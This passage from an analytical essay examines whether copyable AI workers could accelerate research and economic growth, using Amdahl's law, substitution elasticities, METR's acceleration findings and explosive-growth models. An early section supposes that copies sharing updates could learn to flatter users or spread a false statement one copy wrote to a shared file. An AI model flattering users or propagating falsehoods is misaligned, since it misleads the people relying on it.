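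Douglas's forecast for 2026 has therefore only partly come true. Agents can keep useful notes, and researchers can update small models repeatedly with some success. But none of the methods in the July comparison lets a model learn a wide range of work without sometimes losing old skills or absorbing wrong lessons, and pooling the lessons of many copies is even harder.

### Faults that spread

A copy has all the original's faults as well as its skills. Shared learning could add new faults. Transformer points out that if a model updated itself after every conversation, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist. Even well-meaning users could eventually make it forget its original training.

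How far a fault spreads depends on how the copies share what they learn. If a thousand copies average their changes and only one has picked up a bad habit, averaging reduces that change a thousandfold, as it would a rare skill. But if most users give better ratings to answers that flatter them, training will push all the copies in the same direction, and averaging will preserve the change in full. If the copies share a file, a single copy can write a false statement in it and mislead every copy that reads and believes it.

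In the email experiment, a program checked the state of the mailbox after each attempt, and the student learned only from attempts that passed. Most office work has no such test. If a lawyer's client is satisfied with bad advice, the record looks like a success, and distillation would train the next model to give the same advice. People make the same mistake, but they usually pass it to a few colleagues at a time, some of whom may object.

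Goodhart also warned that companies trust current models partly because their weights stay fixed, so what worked yesterday should work today. A model that kept learning could behave differently for different users. Its owner could test every update before sending it to the other copies, but careful tests take time, and the copies would use old knowledge until the tests were finished. The owner could also undo a bad update by restoring earlier weights, but this would erase everything else the copies had learned since those weights were saved, unless someone could separate the fault from the rest.

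## What faster thinking cannot hurry

Testing an update takes time however fast the copies think, and so does much other work. Concrete has to set, a test crop has to grow, and a regulator has to read an application. How much a fast AI could speed up a project therefore depends on how much of the project is thinking.

Amdahl's law, which limits how much extra processors can speed up a program, applies here too. Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and thinking makes up a share p of it. Everything else makes up the remaining 1 − p. If thinking becomes s times as fast, it takes p/s instead of p, while everything else takes as long as before. The new total is (1 − p) + p/s, and the speed-up is the old time divided by the new one:

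speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If thinking takes up 90 percent of a project's time and becomes 100 times as fast, the project takes 0.1 + 0.009, or 0.109, of its original time, which makes it about nine times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking could not make it more than ten times as fast, because the rest of the work would still take a tenth of the original time. The same arithmetic applies to a laboratory, a company or a whole economy.

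| Share of the work that is thinking | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 100 times as fast | Thinking 1,000 times as fast | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

Loosemore and Goertzel's lower threshold for an intelligence explosion was a hundredfold rise in the rate of discovery. Speeding up thinking alone could achieve that only if thinking took up more than 99 percent of research time.

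### When the waiting shrinks too

The formula treats the slow part of the work as fixed, but people would have much more reason to shorten it once thinking was fast. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, 90 of them spent thinking and 10 running experiments. Halving experiment time saves 5 percent of the total. If thinking becomes 100 times as fast, the project takes 10.9 weeks, and experiments take up 92 percent of that time. Halving experiment time then saves 46 percent. Cutting it from ten weeks to two would bring the project down to 2.9 weeks, 34 times as fast as at the start.

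Loosemore and Goertzel thought that better thinkers would find many ways to replace slow experiments with faster ones. An engineer studying how chips are made may have to wait for a silicon crystal to grow, a delay that seems to be set by physics. A cleverer engineer might get the same information from a set of tiny, quick experiments. They admitted that nobody can tell in advance which experiments could be replaced this way, and that some might be impossible to hurry.

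Loosemore and Goertzel also argued that science cannot already be close to its physical speed limit. Companies complain that research staff are scarce and expensive, not that physical processes are too slow. If the number of scientists doubled, some of the newcomers would surely invent faster experiments. Otherwise, science must have run out of talent at the same time as it reached the greatest possible speed of experiment, which they found too much of a coincidence.

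This is a good argument that experiments could get faster, but it doesn't show how much faster. Laboratories tend to be short of scientists and experiments at the same time, because a sensible manager hires scientists until the next one would add less than the same money spent on equipment. If thinkers suddenly became a thousand times as plentiful, experiments would be the main shortage, even if they could be sped up a good deal.

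Other work is slow only because people still have to do it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by letting each advance in AI shrink the share of research tasks that only people can do. If that share fell from 10 percent of the work to 1 percent, the maximum speedup under Amdahl's formula would rise from 10 times to 100 times. The model leaves out computation for experiments, which may be the next bottleneck in AI research.

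### Thinking in place of experiments

AI research also depends on experiments, though they don't require crystals or patients. A researcher who has an idea for a better training method usually has to train a model to find out whether it works, and that takes chips. A company that used copies of an AI as researchers would have far more ideas to test but, at first, the same number of chips.

Whether the extra researchers would help depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage by which companies change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If researchers' pay rises by 1 percent relative to the price of computation, and companies then use 2 percent more computation per researcher, σ is 2.

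When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either holds everything back. At zero they are like left and right shoes. A standard formula, here with equal weights for the two inputs, shows what this means for research:

research effort = (½Kʳ + ½Lʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

K is the computation available for experiments and L is the amount of thinking, and both start at 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L. The table shows how research effort changes if thinking increases and computation stays the same.

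| σ | 100 times as much thinking | 10,000 times as much thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 times the effort | 2.00 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times |

If σ is 0.5, research effort can at most double, so copies beyond the first hundredfold would add almost nothing. Those same copies would change the field greatly if σ were 2.

The economists Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ using 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, the price of computation fell steeply compared with wages, and the companies used much more computation per employee. From the size of that response, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that thinking can replace experiments quite easily.

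They then assumed instead that a useful experiment has to be close in size to the company's largest model. Those models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of computation became cheaper. Under this assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10. In the theory σ cannot be negative, but the estimate was not statistically different from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

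The data are too thin to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for the computation that each company used in research, so they assumed it was always a third of the computation used in training, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of full-sized experiments each company could run never changed, and they warned that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. Either estimate is also hard to apply to an AI workforce, because the companies in the data were getting more and more computation per researcher, while a company that added a million copies would suddenly have far less.

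Limited computation matters much less if small experiments reliably predict the results of large ones. A company could then run a thousand tests at a thousandth of full size with the computation for one full-sized test. A fixed advantage of this kind wouldn't change σ. But if AI researchers became steadily better at drawing conclusions from small tests, they could, like Loosemore and Goertzel's clever engineer, keep loosening the limit set by computation.

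Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, had considered the problem a few months before Whitfill and Wu. Its paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) names two obstacles to very fast progress on a fixed stock of chips. The chips can run only so many experiments at once, and training each new model can take months. The paper argues that better algorithms would ease both by reducing the computation that experiments and training runs need. Forethought estimated that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months. At that rate, after a year the same chips could repeat today's experiments four times as fast, and a training run that now takes 12 weeks would take three. If research sped up, these savings would arrive sooner.

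This reply mostly fails under Whitfill and Wu's second version. A more efficient algorithm lets companies run small experiments with less computing power, but they also use it to train a more capable model with all the chips they have. If experiments must grow with the largest model, a company can run no more of them than before. Forethought's reply therefore works best where researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed ability.

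*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists possible shortages besides chips for experiments: human labour for whatever AI cannot yet do, computation for the final training run, and data.

### From more code to faster progress

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much AI speeds up their own research. The largest figures measure activity. Anthropic reported that its code output in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times its earlier level. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that in the four weeks after the company's model Argon came into use, engineers submitted 30 percent more code changes and withdrew a third fewer, according to Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes' is the wrong question*.

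In a July 2026 note for METR, the researcher Thomas Kwa estimated what the eightfold increase in code meant for research. He used the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. If code and other research work are strong complements, with σ at about 0.5, coding must have become at least 23 times as fast, because researchers would have moved most of the time they saved to other work. If extra code can more easily replace other work, a much smaller speed-up would explain the increase.

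An extreme case shows why such a large speed-up is needed when tasks are complements. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, they could finish only twice as many projects, and so write twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code rules this case out, unless the other work also sped up or much of the code was unnecessary.

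The overall gain is similar under both of Kwa's explanations. If researchers started with half their time on code, they would get about 2.7 times as much done with σ at 0.5 and coding 23 times as fast. With σ at 2, coding would have to be only 4.8 times as fast, and they would get about 2.9 times as much done. These estimates exclude any wait for chips. Kwa presented the assumptions as his own, and others at METR disagreed with them.

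People seem to overestimate how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's May 2026 survey of AI users, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the reported gain in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the organisation's 2025 trial, whose abstract is quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. In that trial, sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each. The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had saved them 20 percent. The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, but the programmers' mistake is a reason to look for a measure that doesn't depend on people's impressions.

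### Twice the pace at Anthropic

METR's most direct evidence on the pace of research comes from its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its researchers studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees for about 11 weeks, ending in late October. They relied heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, and included unreleased Anthropic models.

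Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the finding that the index scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

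METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in the computation used for training was not the cause, but thought other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Most of the help came from AI assisting people rather than doing research by itself.

Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model reported a much larger effect. They estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If they were right and the company's progress only doubled, Amdahl's law implies that AI sped up about 55 percent of the work and left the rest at its old pace. The employees may also have overestimated the effect, as the programmers in the 2025 trial did.

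METR saw no sign that a shortage of new algorithms, data, or computation for training or experiments would significantly hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. This is evidence against Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate, at least for a modest speed-up, unless the company increased its experiments as fast as its use of AI researchers. But METR was not confident in this part of its assessment, which had changed several times as it got more information.

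A limit could also be hard to see at this stage. If a tenth of the work can't be hurried, progress can't exceed ten times the old pace. But when progress is only twice as fast as before, that work takes up a fifth of the time, and a company might barely notice it.

Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team also disagreed among themselves on some points.

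### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's best-known figure from November is that agents now finish 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, up from 23 percent. This measures what AI can do in the laboratory, not how fast the laboratory advances. The company warned that the rise may partly reflect changes in which tasks researchers give them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026).

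People also still supplied most of the important ideas. The researchers who handled the first stage of training for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with the coding agent Codex. One said that his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

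OpenAI's success rates differ so much between tasks that Amdahl's law should matter there. As agents take over the easier tasks, the hard ones take up more of each researcher's day. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI made this point in September and added that computation could become a tighter limit as other obstacles are removed. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but researchers had also received more computation, so AI may not be the only cause.

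*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI asked 101 research employees what they would give up for three months to keep their agents. The median answers were 40 percent of their team's people or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its computation. The employees apparently considered these two losses about equally painful. The questions were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that OpenAI is short of both people and computation.

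*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's October safety report on its new model, found that AI had not significantly sped up the company's research as a whole. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) gives the evidence. The company surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists and examined an internal index built from 92 tests. AI wrote more than 75 percent of its production code, but agents handled only 11.9 percent of code changes entirely on their own in September, up from 7.5 percent in April. People were also still essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training had gone wrong.

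Each company has also measured how fast its models improve:

| Company | Earlier or outside rate | Recent rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own rate before October 2025 | Its rate since then | 1.9 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.091 points a month before April 2026 | 0.118 points a month since then | 1.3 |
| OpenAI | 14 points a year, Epoch AI's estimate for leading models since late 2024 | 16.4 points a year since August 2025 | 1.2 |

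These ratios are less contradictory than they look. Google DeepMind's increase was not statistically significant, but about half a year of data after the April dividing line is too little to rule out a real gain. A ratio of 1.3 is also at the bottom of the range that would not have surprised METR. OpenAI's comparison is between one company and an estimate for the whole field over an overlapping period, so it isn't a before-and-after measurement. The indexes also differ, and unreleased models can greatly change where a trend appears to bend.

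The companies may also really be advancing at different rates. Anthropic might use AI more effectively, or have had more work that AI could take over. All three indexes depend on benchmarks made up mostly of tasks with clear answers. Progress on such tasks could double while progress on research judgement stayed much the same.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview with the Financial Times at the end of November. He said that AI's contribution to its own development was driving the recent leap in Gemini's capabilities (Mathur, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, 2026). He may have had newer models in mind, since Neon, one that he singled out, appeared only in November (Mint, *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*, 2026). AI could also be doing more and more of the work without progress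 clearly accelerating, if the remaining problems are getting harder. The October report attributed Argon's unusually high score to more investment and computation. Kavukcuoglu gave no figures for his claim, so it is weaker evidence than the report.

### A drug that AI found

Most of the work of developing a drug happens outside the computer. In September 2026, the company Insilico Medicine gave the first patient in a Phase 3 trial a dose of rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. A Phase 3 trial is the last large test before a company applies for approval. Insilico calls this the first such trial of a drug from generative AI. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

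Insilico says it took about 18 months to get from a biological target to a candidate compound, which it announced in early 2021. Laboratory tests, earlier trials and preparation then took five and a half years. If the drug is approved on schedule, approval will come about nine years after discovery ended. An AI that did the discovery work instantly would have sped up the whole process by a factor of less than 1.2.

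Fast thinkers could also save some time in the later stages, for instance by planning trials and writing applications, but they could not shorten the time it takes to see how patients respond.

Copies could increase the number of new drugs more than they could shorten the wait for each one. A hundred promising drugs could go through trials at once, given enough patients, doctors and money. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so better candidates could produce up to ten times as many successes without making any trial shorter. Medicine would advance much faster after the first decade, but people who are ill today would still have to wait for trials to finish.

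In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei adapts an idea from economics to think about such limits. He asks about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much more a cleverer mind would achieve on a given task if everything else stayed the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots. Amodei lists several things that could similarly limit the value of intelligence, such as the supply of data, the speed of the physical world and people's willingness to change their rules. Some systems are also so chaotic that more intelligence would hardly help to predict them.

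Amodei expects AI to speed up clinical trials. He blames their slowness largely on drugs that barely work, whose effects are hard to distinguish from chance. He is partly right, because the number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the size of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. The first Covid vaccines, which worked very well against a common disease, went from design to authorisation in less than a year. But for a slow disease, a smaller trial would be quicker to fill and would still have to follow each patient long enough to see a difference.

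### How fast people take things up

A drug also does nothing until doctors prescribe it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that adoption will set the pace of AI's effects, as More had argued in 1998. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing products that use it, and adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. A new model can appear every few months, but to use it a hospital has to retrain staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and satisfy regulators.

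Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Factory owners gained little at first when they replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor. The gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around small motors at each machine and reorganised the work to match. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI. Most used it only occasionally, so it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours.

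Use has grown a great deal since then, and some organisations adopt AI very quickly. According to Infobae, OpenAI's researchers ran 11 times as much agent work per person in October 2026 as in May. They had no regulator to satisfy and could see within a day whether a new tool helped. New companies built around AI would also have no old factory to redesign.

Slow adoption is therefore a much stronger reason to expect gradual change in hospitals, courts and schools than in AI research.

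## Whether copying would raise the rate of economic growth

Economists call a one-time rise in output a level effect and a lasting rise in its growth rate a growth effect. Suppose an economy grows by 3 percent a year. If AI gives output a one-time boost of 50 percent, output stays 50 percent above its old path. If AI instead raises growth to 6 percent a year, output takes about 14 years to get 50 percent above the old path, but after a century it is almost 18 times as large as it would have been.

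Hanson argued in 1998 that faster thinking would produce a one-time jump, but he made an exception for workers that factories could build. The exception matters because labour is the one large input to production that nobody can order more of.

### An input that money can't buy

A standard formula for an economy's output is:

output = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

K is capital (machines, buildings and equipment), L is the number of workers, and A is the level of technology. The exponents roughly match the shares of income that go to capital owners and workers.

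With a fixed number of workers, doubling the number of machines raises output by 23 percent, and multiplying it by a hundred only quadruples output. Each new machine adds less than the last because fewer people are available to run it. Machines also wear out, so an economy that always saves the same share of its output eventually spends all its savings on replacements. From then on, it grows only if the workforce grows or technology improves.

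If a company can buy hardware that does whatever a worker does, each purchase adds to labor (L). Doubling both capital (K) and labor doubles output and therefore savings, which pay for the next doubling. Growth then continues at a steady rate even if technology never improves. That rate depends on how much people save and how much the hardware equivalent of a worker costs.

L includes physical work as well as mental work, though. A human-level AI can do the mental work by definition, but it would need robots to do the rest.

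### Doubling in eight months

Suppose the hardware for one human-equivalent worker costs $50,000 and earns $50,000 a year after electricity, upkeep and replacement. If the owner spends everything it earns on more hardware, the number of workers doubles in:

0.69 × price ÷ yearly earnings = 0.69 years, or about eight months

The factor of 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. The doubling time is less than a year because new workers start earning as soon as the owner buys them. Going from a million workers to a billion takes ten doublings, or about seven years.

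MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar calculation for robots in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They assume that a $100,000 robot working almost around the clock replaces five employees who each earn $50,000 a year. With running costs of $25,000 a year, the robot would pay for itself in less than six months.

Wages would fall if copies kept multiplying, because in the formula above they depend on the amount of capital per worker. If other capital stays the same, wages fall to half their original level when total labour rises tenfold, and to a quarter when it rises a hundredfold. The table applies this to a worker that at first earns $60,000 a year and costs $10,000 to run.

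| Total labour, human and machine | Yearly wage | Earnings after running costs | Time for copies to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| As today | $60,000 | $50,000 | 8 months |
| 10 times | $30,000 | $20,000 | 21 months |
| 100 times | $15,000 | $5,000 | 7 years |

The slowdown would come sooner in any occupation that the copies entered first. But as wages fell, investors would earn more from factories and equipment than from extra copies, so they would put more money into those, which would raise capital per worker and push wages up again. Cheaper hardware would also ease the slowdown.

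Supply also limits the pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the hardware for running models grows 2.5-fold a year, which means it doubles about every nine months, close to the pace in the example. AI can grow that fast while it is a small part of the economy because it can draw money, electricity and factory space away from other uses. Once copies made up much of the workforce, their number could not keep growing faster than the mines, factories and power stations that supply them.

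Building a power station or an advanced factory takes one to three years, not counting permits, although Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in ten months. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine automated factories that can build an equal number of new factories in two years. If three-quarters of them do so and the rest make other goods, the number of factories doubles about every two and a half years. This is far slower than doubling every eight months, but it is still growth of 32 percent a year.

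That rate is just above the usual threshold for explosive growth. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, set the threshold at 30 percent annual growth in world output, about ten times the recent rate.

### Cheaper computers in Hanson's model

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) adds machine workers to a growth model with cautious assumptions. Doubling every input raises output by only about 70 percent, and technology improves at a fixed pace whatever the machines do. The model also assumes that the price of computers halves every two years. Adding machine workers raises annual growth in output from 4.3 percent to 45 percent and cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 18 months. If customers insist on human workers for some services, so that people keep a fifth of labour's former share of output, the doubling time is 27 months.

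Most of this acceleration comes from falling computer prices. If those prices stayed constant in Hanson's model and nothing else changed, growth would be only 4.3 percent with machine workers, compared with 2.9 percent without them. Copying matters so much in the model because it lets computers, whose price falls quickly, take over work from a human population that grows slowly.

Wages in the model fall as fast as computer prices and could drop below what a person needs to live on. People could still become much richer if they owned a constant share of the capital. Hanson assumed they might own such a share, but the model does not guarantee it.

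Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with production experience. In that version, lowering the human share of output from 25 percent to 24.1 percent cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 24 percent, growth accelerates indefinitely. The model's exact growth rates deserve little trust because such a small change affects them so much.

### Karnofsky's duplicator

Copies can also have ideas. In *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky imagines a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that instantly copies a person, memories included, at some cost. He argues that the machine would restart a process that once accelerated economic growth. For most of history, better ideas produced more food, which supported more people, who had more ideas. Then richer families began to have fewer children. New ideas still made people richer but no longer increased the population,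 and growth settled at a roughly steady rate.

Karnofsky illustrates how copying and invention together make growth accelerate, using an economy of 100 people who each produce one unit of goods a year. Copying one person takes ten units, and the 100 people have five ideas a year, which raise productivity by 5 percent. Without new ideas, the population and output would both grow by a steady 10 percent a year. With ideas in proportion to the population, output grows by 15.5 percent in the second year, 33 percent in the tenth and 146 percent in the sixteenth.

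The example makes this look too easy because it assumes that people spend all their output on copies and that new ideas never get harder to find. Karnofsky notes that a larger population speeds up progress only if it grows faster than ideas become harder to find. There is also disagreement about how well the historical data fit his account of steadily accelerating growth. Even so, he thought a real duplicator could make the economy double every year or even every month until it ran short of energy or materials.

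### What workers would have to cost

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, tested this reasoning using an empirical estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues of how quickly American research runs into diminishing returns. The estimate implies that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25 percent. If twice as many workers and machines also produce twice as much, then doubling workers, machines and research effort together multiplies output by about 2.5. Each round of growth then makes a larger one possible, and the growth rate keeps rising.

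Land, minerals and other things people cannot manufacture would weaken this effect. But growth would still accelerate if doubling everything people can manufacture raised output by more than about 60 percent, not counting any gain from research. Erdil and Besiroglu thought the true figure was probably well above that.

They also asked whether copying would be enough without any new technology. Using figures for the American economy, they found that growth would exceed 30 percent a year if:

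cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (share of output saved)^(10/7)

They guessed that an AI worker needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common estimate for the brain. Hardware that fast cost about $15,000 in 2023. At that price, people would have to save about 20 percent of output, as Western countries often have. At the $50,000 in the doubling example, they would have to save about 46 percent. If the brain does ten times as much computation as assumed, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and people would have to save all output.

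A price that lets one owner double a small workforce every eight months would not necessarily produce explosive growth across the whole economy, which would have to equip all those workers and also feed and house its people. The formula leaves out the cost of robots, but it also leaves out any fall in hardware prices, which at the time were halving about every two and a half years.

### Nine reasons it might not happen

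Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections and judged how likely each was to prevent explosive growth.

| Objection | Their main reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Restrictions would have to last for decades, almost everywhere, against huge incentives | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | Energy use could grow about a thousandfold and built-up land a hundredfold | Unlikely |
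| Automation takes too long | The last tasks to go bring the largest gains, so growth is very fast at the end | Unlikely |
| Owners cannot trust AI to do as they intend | People would keep some key jobs, but probably too few | Unlikely |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Agencies' past errors have been small | Unlikely |
| Research proves harder than expected | More workers raise output even without new ideas | Very unlikely |
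| Customers prefer human service | Output could still rise eightfold if people kept a quarter of all tasks | Very unlikely |
| Earlier inventions did not speed up growth | None of them let companies manufacture workers | Very unlikely |
| Physics sets a limit | The limits are very far away | Very unlikely |

The objections are much stronger together than any one of them is alone. Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that, if AI can do nearly all work, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not. They stopped short of a higher estimate because they found several objections credible and because the forecast applied growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them. They also considered any estimate below 20 percent unreasonably low.

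Their reply on regulation is one of the weaker ones. They point out that from the 1780s England banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, and that smugglers defeated both bans. But smuggling a spinning machine was much easier than hiding a data centre and its power station would be. They acknowledge that large data centres are easier to regulate, but they expect better algorithms to reduce the hardware that AI needs.

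Output growing at 30 percent a year would rise a hundredfold in less than 18 years. If land use had to grow in proportion and could increase at most a hundredfold, explosive growth could begin but would last less than two decades.

### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider technology rather than total output, and ask what it would take for the world to make as much technical progress in ten years as it would otherwise make in a hundred. They assume that ideas get harder to find and that researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work (the "stepping-on-toes" effect, with λ at 0.75). They find that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or roughly double every year.

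They expect AI to supply far more than that once it matches human researchers. In their conservative scenario, developers cannot make training runs any larger, and AI does not set off a process of self-improvement. More hardware and more efficient software still increase AI research effort fivefold each year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. In their model, this growth produces more than three hundred years of progress.

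Slow experiments and scarce equipment would reduce that total. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it is generous to allow for this by assuming that ten times as much effort would be required, and their conservative scenario still easily provides that much. They also argue that progress need not be even across fields, because fast progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation could make up for little progress in medicine.

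A more pessimistic assumption is that researchers soon run out of useful work to do in parallel, so each tenfold increase in their number adds the same fixed amount to the rate of progress. Ten million times the effort would then make progress only about 13 times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that on this assumption the case for a century's worth of progress in a decade is no longer clear, especially since the assumption leaves out that ideas get harder to find. They still think that much progress in a decade is more likely than not.

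A century of technological progress in a decade would not by itself be explosive growth. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, technology at its present pace raises productivity by about 1.25 percent a year, which multiplies it by about 3.5 over a century. The same increase in ten years would require productivity growth of about 13 percent a year, far beyond anything the world has experienced but less than half of Davidson's threshold. New investment would raise output further, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest growth to come later, when robots build factories that make more robots. They describe that stage in terms of physical production because they think total output as economists measure it could rise much less.

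### The weakest link

Total output could lag because a task that becomes very cheap also becomes a small part of the economy. Suppose people spend $50 on computing and $50 on nursing, and always want them in the same proportion. If the price of computing falls by 99 percent, the same bundle costs $50.50, and nursing makes up 99 percent of it. Any further fall in the price of computing would save at most 50 cents. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it is the economy-wide counterpart of Amdahl's law.

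The Stanford economist Charles Jones has built the most detailed case that such "weak links" would slow the effects of AI. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet did not change the long-run rate, and perhaps only kept it from falling. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes a passage in which he notes that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, though its user is not 100 million times as productive.

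Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out what would happen if machines could do some tasks in unlimited quantity and nothing else changed:

output multiplies by (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is the share of total output that people spend on those tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, this time between tasks. Software accounts for about 2 percent of the American economy, so with σ at 0.5, free and unlimited software would make the country only 2 percent richer.

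They then let machines do all mental work, which they take to be half of what workers are paid for, or a third of the economy. With σ at 0.3, their preferred value, output rises by 19 percent. This scenario is close to what an unlimited supply of human-level AI would do at first if there were no robots. The gain is a one-time increase in the level of output. Spread over ten years, it would add less than 2 percentage points a year to growth.

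But the calculation leaves out what the replaced office workers would do next. Erdil and Besiroglu's version of the same model moves freed resources into the tasks that remain. The difference is large:

| σ | Extra output if nothing else changes | Extra output if all freed resources move to other work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 238% | 406% |

The right-hand column is an upper limit, since an accountant cannot become an electrician overnight and would need tools as well as training. The gap between the two methods widens as automation spreads. With σ at 0.3, if machines did 95 percent of all tasks without limit, the first method would give 3.6 times today's output and the second about 72 times. Over ten years, a 72-fold rise would mean growth of more than 50 percent a year, so even a one-time rise can count as explosive growth while it lasts.

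Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation helps produce new ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been with steady growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. In that second case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to half a percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work.

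These figures come from a March 2026 draft, and Jones raised some of them in May. His fastest case now reaches 13 percent growth by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent by then because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones does. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take weak links.

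The historical evidence behind the simulations is thin in places. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and estimate how much of each task machines did in different years, a measurement they call "heroic". They estimate that machines in American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. If ChatGPT overestimated the rate of automation by a factor of two, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points. Their σ of 0.3 is also lower than the estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 that Erdil and Besiroglu cite, although those measure substitution between capital and labour rather than between tasks.

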